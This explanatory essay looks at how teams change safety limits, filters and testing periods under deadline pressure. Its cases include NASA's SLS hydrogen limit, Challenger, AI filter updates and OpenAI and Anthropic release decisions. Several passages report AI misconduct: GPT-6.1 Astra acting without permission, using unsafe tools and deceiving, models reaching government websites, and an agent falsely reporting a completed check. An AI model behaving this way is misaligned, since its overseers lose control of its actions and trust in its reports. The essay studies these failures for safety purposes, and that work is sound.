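Someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline should approve the change. *NASA teams take SLS through fueling test to inform launch date* (Gebhardt, 2022) describes such an arrangement. Before the first flight of NASA's Artemis Moon rocket, the batteries in its self-destruct system had passed their 25-day certification limit. NASA wanted to launch without taking the rocket back indoors to retest them, so it needed a waiver, which is recorded permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. The decision was up to the Eastern Range, which would have to destroy the rocket if it flew off course. NASA sent the Range its evidence that the batteries were still good, and the Range could ask for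 more data before deciding.

A waiver of this kind covers particular launch attempts. Changing the limit itself affects every later launch as well, so it needs stronger evidence.

The team records the old and new settings, the reason for the change, the data, both error rates, who approved the change and who objected. This record helps later investigators and lets the team see small changes adding up. Five changes that each lower recall by one percentage point take a filter from 95% to 90%, even though each can look negligible compared with the previous version. The team should therefore also compare every new version with the original.

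Finally, the team decides in advance what would reverse the change, specifying a measurement, a value and a person. For example, if recall on a monthly set of new harmful prompts falls below 93%, the engineer on duty restores the old threshold without needing approval. The measurement has to be one that somebody will actually take, because a team that waits for users' complaints will see many reasons to loosen the filter further and few to tighten it again.

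### NASA's hydrogen limit

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis missions, burns liquid hydrogen. The fuel enters through a connector near the rocket's base that has to seal at about −253 °C and then pull apart at liftoff. The connector has one plate on the ground side and one on the rocket side, and NASA fills the cavity between them with helium. A line carries gas from the cavity to an instrument that measures its hydrogen content, as an engineer explains in NASASpaceflight's *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives* (2022).

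During the 2022 launch campaign, the limit for hydrogen in the cavity was 4%. NASA had kept that figure since the Space Shuttle, according to MeteoWeb's *Luna, ancora problemi nel nuovo test del razzo della missione Artemis II* (2026). It is based on ordinary air, where, as Gebhardt notes, hydrogen becomes flammable at about 4%. But the helium in the cavity is there to keep oxygen out, and a mixture of 4% hydrogen and 96% helium cannot burn because it contains no oxygen.

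The old limit therefore included a safety margin, though nobody could have told its size from the number alone. The limit protected against leaking hydrogen coming into contact with air. John Honeycutt, who chaired the Artemis II mission management team, told reporters that this could cause a small flame that goes out or "something much worse than that", Aerospace America reported in February 2026. The reading in the cavity measures that danger indirectly.

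The limit caused problems for NASA in 2022. In one rehearsal, an operator opened a vent valve just in time and the reading stopped at 3.9%. On September 3, detectors registered 8%. The leak came back each time the team tried to fix it, and NASA called off the launch. According to an entry in the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's incident database, readings that year exceeded the limit by a factor of two or three. The rocket flew in November, without a crew.

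Before the next rocket reached the pad, NASA raised the limit to 16%. After a fuelling test in February 2026, launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson said an outside test agency had introduced hydrogen to see when it would ignite, and "at 16% you could not". Honeycutt also attributed the change to test data.

Such tests are the right kind of evidence because they address the hazard the old limit was meant to prevent. The 4% figure came from hydrogen in air, but NASA needed to know whether hydrogen would ignite under the conditions in the cavity. If the tests reproduced those conditions well, they showed that the old limit was stopping launches at concentrations that could not catch fire.

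How much the tests prove depends on details that Blackwell-Thompson's reported remarks do not include. One is the number of attempts. If an agency tries $n$ times and gets no ignition, the highest ignition probability that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After ten attempts, this is about 26%. It takes about 300 attempts to bring it down to 1%. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent and ignores what chemists know about hydrogen, which may well justify more confidence.)

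Another is how much air was in the mixture. Ignition in the cavity depends on how much oxygen gets past the helium as well as how much hydrogen there is, and a damaged seal might affect both. Discussing NASA's work on the leaks, Honeycutt said that ground tests of valves and seals could be only so realistic because the connection is so complex. Anyone designing the ignition tests, which he was not discussing, would also have had to decide what a real leak looks like.

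The remarks also leave open where ignition begins. A 16% limit leaves ample margin if ignition begins at 30%, but almost none if it begins at 17%. Nuclear engineers set a trip point far enough below the dangerous value to cover instrument error, and a fuelling team also has to allow for the hydrogen that keeps leaking while valves close. A limit set at the highest concentration known to be safe would leave no room for either. The limit was also going up just as the rocket was about to carry four astronauts, which made a mistake more dangerous.

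The new limit had its first full test on February 2, 2026, in a rehearsal that included fuelling the rocket. The team noticed a leak at around 12:30 p.m. When the reading reached 16%, it stopped the hydrogen and reversed the flow, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026) records two such stops. The team then let the connector warm up so the seal could settle, a procedure from the first mission, and filled the tank. With this method, the leak stayed between 12% and 14%, according to AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next*.

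The leak had stabilised but not stopped. When the team pressurised the tank for the last part of the countdown, the reading rose quickly past 16%, and the automatic launch sequencer halted the count with 5 minutes and 15 seconds to go, as Dinner reports in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks on its Artemis moon rocket* (2026).

| Occasion | Reported hydrogen reading | Over the 4% limit? | Over the 16% limit? |
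|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal, 2022 | 3.9% | No | No |
| Launch attempt, September 3, 2022 | 8% | Yes | No |
| Fuelling test, September 21, 2022 (smaller seal) | 5% | Yes | No |
| Rehearsal, February 2026, when the team twice stopped filling | Above 16% | Yes | Yes |
| Rehearsal, February 2026, filling after the connector had warmed up | 12–14% | Yes | No |
| Rehearsal, February 2026, tank pressurised | Above 16% | Yes | Yes |

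The change made a difference, because the leak that NASA managed while it finished filling the tank in 2026 was at least three times the old limit. NASA also enforced the new limit. When the leak exceeded it, NASA gave up the February launch dates and replaced two seals rather than look for a reason to allow 18%.

A partial fuelling on February 12 was inconclusive because a fault in the ground equipment reduced the flow of hydrogen, though NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that leak rates were much lower than before. The Irish Examiner's *Nasa conducts second rocket fuel test ahead of Artemis moon mission* reports that in a second full rehearsal later that month, the team counted down to the last half-minute as planned, with what NASA called minimal leakage, well within the safety limits. A separate problem with the rocket's helium then disrupted the plan for a March launch, according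 to Scientific American.

This shows that the higher limit had not fixed the connector, but not whether 16% was the right number, since a leak that does not ignite could have been safe or lucky. Isaacman promised to redesign the fuel connections before Artemis III, according to Newsday. Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) reports that NASA was testing a version with two seals by November 2026.

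### The filters for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed its filters for Claude Fable 5 at least twice in the two months after the launch on June 9, 2026, once to make a filter stricter and once to make one looser. Each time, the company published a striking percentage, which readers can interpret only if they know what it is a share of.

The cybersecurity filter has to sort requests in a field where attackers and defenders do much the same things. In a post from July, Anthropic divides these requests into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as requests for ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, until it has better ways of checking who is asking. The company would mostly like to allow low-risk work, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth group is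 benign work, which includes debugging and log analysis.

The safety margin is mainly in the low-risk group. Anthropic says it blocks "a large fraction" of those requests so that fewer high-risk ones get through, but it does not give the fraction.

One of the boundaries depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Once a rival model can find a certain kind of flaw, requests to find that kind move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, even though Fable 5 has not changed. This is reasonable, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can use another. But if every developer sets its limits by what competitors have released, all the limits can loosen together without anyone finding that the hazard has shrunk. A team using a relative limit should record what it is comparing with and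 periodically check whether the absolute risk is still acceptable.

Anthropic says the cyber classifier it added before restoring access on July 1 blocked over 99% of attempts to use the one reported technique, but it does not say how many attempts it tested. The share of all harmful cyber requests that the filter catches could be higher or lower. Anthropic also does not give a rate for the extra harmless coding requests that the classifier flags. US government researchers tested the filters from before and after the change, which is the comparison that change control calls for, but the public has only their overall judgment that both are very strong.

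In biology, by contrast, Anthropic announced on August 7 an 85% reduction in "fallbacks", its word for switching a request to the weaker model. It had expected its very broad launch filter to frustrate users, but accepted this because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

The 85% reduction is relative to the number of biology fallbacks before the update in Anthropic's own testing across its products, not to all biology requests or all requests. If the old filter had diverted 95 of every 100 biology requests, for example, the new one would still divert about 14, some of them on purpose. Anthropic says that virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to the weaker model, and that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

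| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect | Share of what? | Published effect on false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Very broad biology filter | "Almost all" diverted | Biology queries | None |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Over 99% blocked | Attempts with one reported technique | For that technique only |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer diverted | Earlier biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing | None |

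Anthropic's August announcement gives no false-negative rate, before or after the change, only the general assurance that the new classifier still works.

The 85% figure cannot fill that gap, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose the old filter diverted 9,500 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 1,425. Those 1,425 might include all 20 harmful requests or only 12. If only 12, the new filter misses 40% of the harmful requests that the old one caught, but those eight misses account for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the 85% reduction.

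Anthropic may have measured recall and kept the result private. Publishing one recall figure for each version, measured on the same set of harmful prompts, would let outsiders judge whether the filter had become more accurate or merely more lenient. It would also help attackers very little, unlike publishing the particular requests that get past the filter, which a company has good reason to withhold.

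Anthropic has begun to write down in advance its conditions for tightening a filter. Its July post proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, according to how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily someone could find them. Staff can raise the initial score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it, which makes the rule useful under deadline pressure. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company says it will start on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. These rules only help once someone has found and reported a jailbreak.

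### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for AI software, which its makers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

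In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for each change that sets out what data the maker will collect, how it will retrain the model and test the result, what counts as a pass, and how it will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

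A hypothetical device flags brain scans that show signs of bleeding. The plan for updating it lets the maker retrain the model on images from new types of scanner and reset the threshold. The new version must catch at least 92% of bleeds in a fresh set of scans and wrongly flag no more than 8% of healthy ones. The current version catches 92% and wrongly flags 7%, while the retrained one catches 94% and wrongly flags 9%.

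The new version fails, so the maker cannot release it under the plan, even though some doctors would prefer it. To release it anyway, the maker has to make a separate case to the FDA. Because the plan set the numbers in advance, a product manager who wants the update out this month has no basis for arguing that it should pass.

A plan like this can cover only changes that the maker foresaw and that keep the device within its intended use. NASA could have written a plan in 2022 for replacing a seal, but probably not for discovering that its limit was based on the wrong gas mixture. The plan also depends on fresh test data for each retrained version.

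AI developers could use the same method for routine updates to their filters. A plan might let engineers reset a threshold after each model update, as long as recall on a protected set of harmful prompts does not fall and the false-positive rate stays within a stated range. This would suit cases like Shire and Kim's frozen thresholds, which could drift far from their targets when the underlying model changed. Without a regulator, however, the developer would need someone else with the power to reject changes that fall outside the plan.

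### Reviewing alarm limits

Chemical plants and refineries have thousands of alarms, and engineers have good reasons to change many of the alarm limits. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, treats this as continuous work. It defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm.

The plant reviews each proposed alarm in a process called rationalization. A team writes down the likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, how long that takes, and the resulting limit and priority. The plant keeps this record so an engineer who wants to change the limit years later can see what it was for.

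In an invented example, a tank has an automatic shutdown at 95% full. The level can rise by at most one percentage point a minute, and the operator needs eight minutes to find the fault and close a valve. The alarm must therefore sound at 87% or lower. It is set at 80%, but normal filling takes the tank to 82% several times a day, so the operator has learned to silence the alarm.

Raising the limit to 86% gets rid of those false alarms and still leaves nine minutes. Although this loosens a safety limit, it probably makes the plant safer, because an alarm is now more likely to indicate a real problem. But if normal filling took the tank to 89%, no limit would work well, because an alarm set at 90% to avoid false alarms would sound too late. The plant would have to fill the tank more slowly, respond faster or find a better warning sign, even if that was inconvenient.

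Engineers can also quiet an alarm without moving the limit. If a level wobbles around 86%, the alarm may go on and off every few seconds. Engineers can add a deadband, so that the alarm clears only after the level has dropped to, say, 84%. This stops the repetition without delaying the first warning.

Under the standard, plants monitor how their alarm systems perform, so they can find problems without waiting for complaints. The standard suggests that about six alarms an hour is likely to be acceptable for one operator, and that about twelve is the most one can manage. Engineers first review the few alarms that account for most of the activations. They make permanent changes through a procedure that requires authorisation and a record. An operator can silence a nuisance alarm for a while, which the standard calls shelving, but the system tracks shelved alarms and restores them after a set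 time so that a temporary fix does not become permanent unnoticed.

These totals can also mislead, since a plant can get down to six alarms an hour by deleting the ones that matter. The written reasons for each alarm prevent this, because an engineer who wants to delete one has to explain how the plant will manage without it.

### When strict control protects a bad limit

If every change needs new evidence, two measurements and an outside approval, people will put up with bad limits because changing them is too much trouble. A limit that is too strict will also keep doing harm until the paperwork is finished.

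Unnecessary alarms can contribute to accidents. In 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Many of the alarms were unnecessary, though each may have seemed prudent to the engineer who added it, and the important warnings got lost among them.

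NASA's old hydrogen limit may have had a similar side effect. Dinner reports that leaks during rehearsals for the first Artemis mission sent the rocket back to its assembly building three times in six months. NASA officials now suspect that the slow, shaky trip to the pad contributes to the leaks, although they don't have the data to prove it. If they are right, an overly strict limit could contribute to further leaks by adding unnecessary trips.

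With AI filters, the harm is mostly that people lose help. Fable 5 was available for about 40 days between its launch and the August update, not counting the weeks when nobody could use it. During those days, people who asked about lab results or symptoms often got a weaker model's answer, and the better answer might have mattered for some of them.

A team can estimate the harm and benefit of a delay with the same figures it uses to set the threshold. In the invented service with a million requests a day, the stricter threshold blocked about 9,000 more harmless requests a day than the looser one and caught 30 more harmful ones. Keeping the stricter threshold during a two-week review would therefore block about 126,000 more harmless requests and catch 420 more harmful ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the delay does more harm than good, and the team should hurry. If a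 miss is 1,000 times as bad, the delay is worthwhile even if the team eventually makes the change.

But to make this estimate, the team has to know roughly how many harmful requests the stricter threshold catches, and someone in a hurry most wants to skip measuring that. Where the harm could be catastrophic, a two-week review may still be worth doing even if it prevents no harm nine times out of ten.

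A team can avoid much of the delay. It can keep a labelled set of harmful prompts ready, so that measuring both error rates takes an afternoon. It can agree on routine changes in advance, as device makers do, and use the full procedure only for other changes. It can also let staff tighten a filter immediately in an emergency. The emergency setting should expire unless someone justifies keeping it, because a hasty tightening can also be a mistake.

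Old limits should also have a review date, by which their owners must show what the limits still protect against. Under most procedures, only the person who wants a change has to produce evidence, so a limit can stay in place after its justification is gone because nobody has time to challenge it. With a review date, the 4% hydrogen limit would have been reviewed long before a rocket was on the pad with a launch window about to close.

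## Safety testing when time is short

Testing usually comes near the end of a project, so if earlier work runs late and the launch date stays the same, the team has less time to test, perhaps three days instead of thirty. If everything it checks in those three days works, the launch summary looks as good as it would have after thirty, although the team knows much less about the product.

### How much a clean result proves

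Suppose testers give an AI agent a series of tasks and count how often it does something dangerous. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. This is where the earlier formula for hydrogen ignition comes from, and with 30 or more runs there is a simple approximation:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

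The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The figures in the table are for testers who can complete ten runs a day.

| Clean runs | Days of testing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | about 10% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | about 3% | 37% | 90% |
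| 300 | 30 | about 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 300 | about 0.1% | almost zero | 5% |

If users give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a team with 300 clean test runs can't rule out about 1,000 failures a day, and a team with only 30 can't rule out nearly 10,000.

People can come to read such a result as "safe" without anyone lying. A tester reports no failures in 30 runs. Her manager shortens this to "no failures found" in the launch summary, and the executive who approves the launch concludes that the agent doesn't fail. If the manager had written that the failure rate could be as high as 10%, the executive might have asked for more tests.

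A longer test can even look worse. Suppose one team sees no failures in 30 runs and another sees one failure in 300. The second team's upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 10% for the first, but an executive who counts only failures will prefer the first product.

The calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hurried team can get 300 runs by trying 30 situations ten times each. If the agent always fails in 1% of situations and never in the others, the repeats add no information, and the team has a 74% chance of missing the problem. To find rare conditions that cause failures, the team needs to test more situations, which usually take longer to prepare than repeats.

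### What more runs cannot replace

An AI model may be able to help with a dangerous task but fail to do so when first asked, so testers have to try different approaches, give the model software tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material). This takes skilled people and a lot of time. Ten testers working 40 hours a week would need almost twelve weeks to match the roughly 4,700 hours spent attacking Sharma and colleagues' filter.

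A short schedule can also force testers to start before the product is finished. They then test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development, while other engineers keep changing it. Their results apply to the released version only if the later changes made no difference to safety. Shire and Kim's frozen filters showed how much an update can matter. A team can reduce this risk by leaving time to repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

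Investigating odd results also takes time. Suppose that in one run an agent reports completing a check it never carried out. The cause could be a fault in the test software or a tendency to deceive, and the team may need several days to read the logs and try variations. If the launch is tomorrow, the team may be tempted to call the result a glitch.

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts, shows what can go wrong when a team tests each part of a mission but never the whole. In December 2019, it launched on its first flight to the International Space Station, uncrewed. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from its rocket, but it read the time too early, so its clock was wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, it behaved as if it were at a different stage of the flight and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station.

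Boeing had tested the software in segments. The launch test ended before the wrong clock setting had any effect, and the test of the next stage did not start from that setting. A longer test covering both stages would have exposed the error. John Mulholland, who ran the programme for Boeing, said in 2020 that a full run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that splitting it up had seemed more sensible to his team. He denied that they had knowingly cut corners.

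During the flight, the clock error led engineers to recheck other software. They found a second mistake that could have made the capsule collide with its service module after the two separated, and they corrected it a few hours before the capsule returned to Earth. They might have missed it if they had treated the first error as isolated.

NASA's review of Starliner made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, according to its public summary from July 2020. One is to run an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much of the real hardware as possible. The summary does not list schedule pressure as a cause, and NASA kept the full list of recommendations private because it contained Boeing's proprietary information. Starliner is therefore good evidence for end-to-end testing, but it does not show that a deadline led Boeing to skip the test. Skipping it was expensive,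 as Boeing set aside $410 million, mainly for a second flight without a crew.

### OpenAI's shorter test periods

People involved in testing OpenAI's models did blame the schedule. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, including o3, which was about to launch. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had up to six months. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

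A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that they had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed anything that took so long to find. As an illustration, suppose testers have an even chance of finding some capability within eight weeks, and are equally likely to find it in any week if they haven't already. In one week, their chance is

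$$1 - 0.5^{1/8} \approx 8\%$$

Even this may be too high, because testers spend some of the first week learning how a new model behaves.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its promised fine-tuning tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released.

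OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, and that it needed less time because it had automated some tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests.

This reply weakens the comparison between six months and a few days, although it does not dispute that test periods had become shorter. Software that runs 3,000 tests overnight gives a tighter bound than a person who runs 300 in a month. But automation mostly helps with tests that someone has already designed. In 2025 it was less useful for finding a capability nobody had thought to look for, or for working out what an odd result meant.

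Most of the critics were anonymous. One, who was still testing for OpenAI, called the approach reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. Without the test records, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost by shortening the tests.

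A similar complaint had surfaced a year earlier, in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet its May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," said a source whom Windows Central also quotes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Post that the company had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

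The early invitations suggest that managers expected a pass, though they do not prove that the tests were poor. A tester who finds a serious problem in that situation has to ask for a delay nobody planned for.

### What has changed since

OpenAI answered some of these complaints in the following months. It tried to find the worst that a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss, a model released in August 2025 that anyone can download. Outside experts reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the fine-tuning process in response (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The extra work made particular sense here because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

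OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of GPT-5 with fewer safeguards, so they could see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Some could also read the model's written reasoning, which makes deliberate underperformance easier to spot. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result. But it provides early checkpoints, reviews what assessors want to publish and sets no minimum test period.

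By late 2026, some outside evaluators no longer had to wait until just before a launch to test a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had placed people from METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do), SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who follow a model throughout its development can start difficult tests early and are less likely to have to learn about the model in a rush in the final week. OpenAI made the same commitment, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

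### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28, a day before its developer conference, it said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

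In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. But it was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. If OpenAI had measured only how many tasks the model finished, Astra would probably have looked like an improvement.

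OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression and keep working on the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A fixed launch date tends to prevent this kind of investigation.

The company gave no scores and did not say exactly what standard the model had missed, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was. The test result may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had disclosed just days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies during internal work, so a launch that went badly would have been especially embarrassing. Still, it gave up a planned launch because of a safety result when it could have rewritten the release criteria.

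### What Anthropic delayed

In an essay on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays. The press disagreed about what was delayed. Johnson wrote that Anthropic had put off a model's release by six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause in release and then said the company had pushed back training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentioned only training.

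The six weeks apply to training. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January", a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei also says, in another passage of the essay that Johnson quotes, that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable models of their time), with no fixed end date.

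| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied by January | Better alignment and protection against theft of the model |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers | Filters that meet the standard for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | More testing, monitoring and controls |
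| Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days | Slowing the process by which AI improves AI |

The pretraining delay gave Anthropic time to prepare before creating a model that may be harder to control or protect, rather than more time to test a finished one. Anthropic moved staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

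He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. These claims are compatible because delaying the start of one training run can reduce a company's lead even while its researchers continue their other work.

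Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company had already told prospective investors in October about a pretraining delay of more than a month. The author accepts that some part of the schedule probably moved, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. Even a real delay may have been a small sacrifice if the company had other work for the same staff and computers.

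Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment and doesn't apply to the company's safety and security research. Amodei recommends that lawmakers require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They don't measure how much safer the new models would be, which depends partly on whether a company uses the time to test them.

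### Minimum periods and stopping rules

A company can keep a launch date from cutting its testing short by setting a minimum testing period, such as 30 days between the final version and the launch. Or it can use a stopping rule, which lets testers finish only when the evidence meets a standard.

A minimum period is easy to enforce because outsiders need to know only when the final version was ready and when the product launched. A manager also cannot shorten it with statistical arguments. The period leaves time to find problems that nobody knew to include in a test plan. But it has to start with the final version, or a team could count from an early checkpoint and keep making changes.

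But 30 days of testing may produce very little evidence. A team that completes one run a day has only the 10% bound at the end. A harmless update has to wait as long as a dangerous new model, and if the dangerous model needs 60 days, people may treat the 30-day minimum as permission to stop. The same wait also gives up more progress as development speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. If so, a company that waits 30 days now gives up about as much progress as it would have by waiting 60 days a year earlier.

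A stopping rule bases the length of the wait on what the team has learned. Suppose the rule requires 300 clean runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails 0.1% of the time still has a 26% chance of being rejected by bad luck. If the team repairs the agent and starts again after even one failure, the new set of runs takes another 30 days at ten runs a day.

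The team can make such rejections less likely by testing for about 17 more days. If it requires 473 runs with at most one failure, the agent with the 1% failure rate still has about a 5% chance of passing, but the better agent's chance rises from 74% to 92%. The team has to choose this rule before testing starts. If it plans to require 300 clean runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, the worse agent's chance of passing rises to about 7.5%. Repeating the test until the agent passes would raise that chance much further.

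The main drawback of a stopping rule is that nobody knows when testing will end. Customers and sales staff may have to wait indefinitely, and pressure to shorten the test becomes pressure to lower the standard of evidence. A stopping rule also works best for failures that testers can count. Deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes judgment, and Lifland expects that disputes over such decisions can't be avoided given the current state of risk assessment. thezvi worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much.

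Fixed periods also require judgment. Under the 14-day wait, someone at Anthropic has to decide which models count as new frontier models and which research is for safety. For example, a model could help with a monitoring tool that also makes later models easier to train.

A team can combine the two approaches by requiring at least 30 days of testing and, for failures it can count, at least 300 clean runs on the final version. The 30 days give testers time to look for unexpected problems, and the run requirement keeps the team from launching just because the month is over. Anthropic's pretraining delay is similar. It lasts at least six weeks and is extended if the company is not satisfied. But Anthropic has not published what would satisfy it, so an outsider who learns that pretraining began in January will not know whether the company met its standard.

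## Loosening limits, filters and release criteria to keep a schedule

A team that finds a problem before launch can still keep its launch date by loosening the rule that the problem breaks. NASA waived a limit on the Space Shuttle's boosters for successive flights, Uber delayed the emergency braking in its test cars, and AI developers have rewritten their conditions for releasing a model. All of them gave reasons for these changes, some of which were good.

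### The Challenger booster seals

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the failure back through years of tests, memos and launch reviews.

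Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings, so at first no ring damage was acceptable.

A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and the basic design did not change.

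In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's own rules required a dependable backup, so the Shuttle could keep flying only with a waiver. An official at headquarters signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

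Over the next two years, the amount of damage that NASA accepted grew with the amount it found.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in both boosters; Thiokol predicted a maximum of 0.090 inches | To fly, accepting that some erosion might occur |
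| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring, on the coldest launch so far | To fly, calling the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | To restrict launches, then waive the restriction each time |

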